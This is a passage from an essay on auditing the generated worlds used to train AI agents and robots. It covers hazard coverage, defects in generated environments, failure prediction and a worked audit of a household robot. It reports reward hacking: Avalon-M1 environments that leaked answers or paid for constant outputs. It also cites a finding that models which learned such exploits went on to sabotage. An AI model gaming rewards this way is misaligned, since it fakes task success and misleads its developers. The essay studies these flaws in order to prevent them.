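Software can do part of the search for an agent's triggering conditions. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to predict how an episode will unfold from a given starting configuration, including whether a particular trained agent will fail. A tester can then search many configurations without running each one in the real environment.

But a list of conditions under which the agent fails leaves out cases where it completes the task but causes harm. *SafeCasa* (2026) examined a robot moving objects between counters, cabinets, sinks and stoves. The robot dropped things and collided with obstacles in successful runs as well as failed ones. A reward for putting the object in the right place would not reveal these drops and collisions.

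Most of the 21 household task designs in *OopsieVerse* (2026) can be completed either in an easy way that may damage something or in a safer way that takes more care. If a training world with such tasks rewards only reaching the goal, the agent will probably learn the easy way.

Flaws in the world are another hazard because training can teach an agent to exploit them, whereas a car under test gains nothing from an error in the simulator. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 environments revealed part of the reference answer to the model. In 16, a constant answer or a copy of the input earned much of the score. In one of these, a constant answer earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

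A flawed training world may also worsen a model's behavior outside that world. Zarov and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and others, who found that models that learned to exploit rewards in coding environments also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage.

An auditor should therefore add to the usual hazard analysis the question of how a model could score with the least effort. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that trivial strategies, such as doing nothing or always giving the same answer, score about zero. Blocking one exploit often led their model to another, so they advise fixing the underlying property that makes the exploits possible. For instance, generating new test cases for every attempt makes any table of memorised answers useless.

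Training worlds can also penalise correct behaviour. If the environment crashes and returns a score of zero, the agent learns to avoid whatever it was doing at the time, even if that was correct.

### Can the generator make the missing cases?

Checking and repairing generated worlds improved training in an experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. They had a language model generate 500 websites with 6,842 tasks. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Automatic checks and repairs raised that share to 94.8%, and agents trained on the repaired sites did better on three existing benchmarks.

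A broken link can be repaired, but repair is much harder if the generator can't produce the situation at all. *ReGen* (2025) builds simulated scenarios around a requested behaviour. Every scenario in which a robot had to open a table door failed because the system could not place objects inside the table's compartment, so asking for more of these scenarios would not have helped.

Learned generators have a less visible version of the problem. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that robot training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A generator trained on few examples of dropped cups may not be able to depict one accurately.

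Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this effect. They altered successful robot actions, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and ran them in a simulator to see which failed. A released model that predicts the results of a robot's actions scored 79% of 484 confirmed failures as successes. The figure was 80% after further training on the model's original data. It fell to between 30% and 43% in four training runs that added the altered actions and their true results to the data.

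In the run that reached 30%, the repair also raised the share of real successes that the model wrongly scored as failures, from 31% to 38%. On another group of tasks, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but this was because it predicted failure almost every time. An auditor who checked only for failures scored as successes would have rated that model well.

Evidence is mixed on how well generators reproduce robot failures. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a generator whose final training used only successful demonstrations still produced realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. But that paper offers examples, whereas *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven models and found substantial gaps in how well they reproduce the causes and stages of robot failures.

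A generator therefore needs a separate check for each hazard it is supposed to produce. For a robot, the auditor can run a sample of failing actions on hardware or in a conventional simulator and compare the results with the generator's output. If the generator fails this check, the missing cases have to come from another source, which may mean staging accidents with real cups.

A generator used only for training can sometimes be less realistic, as the Qwen Team's simulated search engine showed.

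### Who sets the pass mark?

A safety case for a self-driving car can compare the car's performance with accident statistics or with that of a competent, careful driver. No equivalent standard exists for a general agent, and human performance is a poor benchmark for tasks that people don't do.

Individual hazards can have their own pass marks. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog must not spill it on either. Judging this doesn't require a model of how a careful person would carry the drink. But someone still has to decide how rare spills must be, and the paper acknowledges that meeting its requirements would not guarantee safety in every possible home.

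A developer can therefore write a safety case for each hazard. The training worlds can support only part of that case, because they show what the agent has practised. A separate test is needed to show how the agent actually behaves.

Outside assessment has no real counterpart yet, because no rule like UN R185 requires developers to justify their training worlds to an assessor. The nearest practice is internal. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system that turns ordinary software into training environments, each agent that builds an environment works with a second agent that audits it. The auditing agent has instructions to treat the builder as an adversary and to distrust its comments and unverified screenshots. This audit is useful but not independent, because the same designers chose both agents and wrote the checklist. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review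 of agents that act in digital and physical settings, found more widely that the evidence that agents can act in more places is stronger than the evidence that anyone can independently verify what they did.

### Feedback during training and afterwards

In-service feedback carries over best, because training produces a log of every episode and failures injure nobody. General Reasoning audited its environments before the *Avalon-M1* run and every one to three days during it, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round. The team looked for warning signs, such as many sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed what the model had done in the three best sessions in each environment. They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Agents exposed many kinds of flaw that reviewers had not found in the code.

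This method finds faults in existing worlds, but developers also need reports from deployed agents to find missing ones. If a household robot drops a cup on a dark landing, developers can check whether training included dark landings and add some if it didn't. Driving fleets' incidents improve lists of driving scenarios in the same way, but no one has tested whether this works as well for agents.

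### Auditing a household robot's worlds

Suppose a company in Norhaven has trained a household robot in generated worlds and asks an auditor to check those worlds. The figures are invented, and the audit format is an untested proposal.

The auditor's list combines ten tasks, five settings and four disturbances, which gives 200 bins. One bin is "carry a drink, in a dim hallway, with a child walking past". The generator produced worlds for 184 of them (92%). The 16 missing bins all involve taking something out of a cupboard, because the generated doors don't open.

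Of the 184 realised bins, 34 are invalid. In some, cups pass through tables, and in others the robot gets the maximum score for standing still. That leaves 150 valid bins, so valid coverage is 150 / 200 = 75%. The true figure may be lower, because automatic auditors like those Yang and colleagues tested miss many defects.

The auditor then looks at the training log, which contains 3.2 million episodes.

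| Where the robot trained | Share of episodes | Number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a drink across an empty, well-lit kitchen (one valid bin) | 60% | 1,920,000 |
| The other 148 valid bins, excluding the one below | 28% | 895,904 |
| The 34 invalid bins | 12% | 384,000 |
| Carrying a drink past a child in a dim hallway (one valid bin) | 0.003% | 96 |

The empty kitchen and the dim hallway each count as one valid bin, although the robot practised in the kitchen 20,000 times as often. The 96 hallway episodes make six groups of 16 attempts. If the robot at first succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance that it fails all 96 is 0.99⁹⁶, or 38%. In that case, it would have learned nothing in the hallway from a pass-or-fail reward.

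One way to express the imbalance is the effective number of bins, where pᵢ is the share of episodes in bin i:

N_eff = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

If the robot had spent equal time in all 184 realised bins, N_eff would be 184. Here it is at most 2.8, because the kitchen alone contributes 0.6² = 0.36 to the sum. "75% coverage" therefore describes the training very poorly. The training may still have been good, since a robot may need a lot of practice at holding a cup level before it can do anything else.

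The auditor should report the 75% together with:

- the names of the 16 missing bins and the reason for them
- the 12% of episodes that took place in invalid bins, with those that rewarded the wrong behaviour listed separately
- for each valid bin, the number of episodes, the share of groups with differing scores, and the success rate early and late in training
- the robot's results in each bin in new worlds, preferably from a different generator

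The last item matters most for the hallway, because we can't tell from the training log whether the robot learned enough in the kitchen to cope in the hallway. If it completes 300 new hallway tests without a spill, the formula used for death-free miles gives 95% confidence that it spills in fewer than 1% of such situations. That result applies only to generated hallways until someone compares them with real ones.

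The auditor could then report that the worlds include the hallway, that the robot hardly practised there, and that the evidence for safe behaviour comes from the 300 tests. Given only a coverage figure, a reader might have taken the training as evidence of safe behaviour.

### Coverage or variety?

There is a precedent for extending coverage reasoning to training, since safety engineers already apply it to training data under EASA's guidance for aviation and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes counting the kinds of road context in a route planner's training data.

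Abbaspour and colleagues found that, even in driving, publishers of data sets often call them "diverse" without stating a coverage target or comparing the data with the conditions the car will meet.

The opposing view is that a general agent must cope with worlds nobody has listed, so developers should give it as many different worlds as possible. Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that practising more tasks under one set of rules can't teach an agent to adapt when the rules change. Some results fit this view. *Agent-World*'s scores rose with the number of environments. The *Avalon-M1* model's average on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, although its developers chose worlds by learning progress and had no coverage target.

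An inventory of worlds may also not show what an agent has learned. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examined a training method in which agents predict what they will see next. The researchers replaced the correct answers with observations from other moments. The agents then predicted much less accurately but kept a substantial part of their improvement on tasks. They had learned to consider more actions and get stuck in loops less often, habits that don't depend on the content of any particular world.

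The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues want developers to report coverage, as well as whether the worlds run, how reliable their feedback is, how complex they are and how much they cost. They also accept that variety of worlds matters less when an agent will work under fixed rules. The experiment with 200 environments shows that adding more worlds can be worse than choosing a few carefully.

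Variety plus tests in unfamiliar worlds seems the better approach for general skills, because nobody knows which situations to list and the tests measure the result directly. But relying on variety is a mistake for serious hazards that someone can name. The Norhaven robot trained in 184 kinds of situation and still had almost no practice at passing a child with a hot drink. Only an auditor with that situation on a list would have looked for it.
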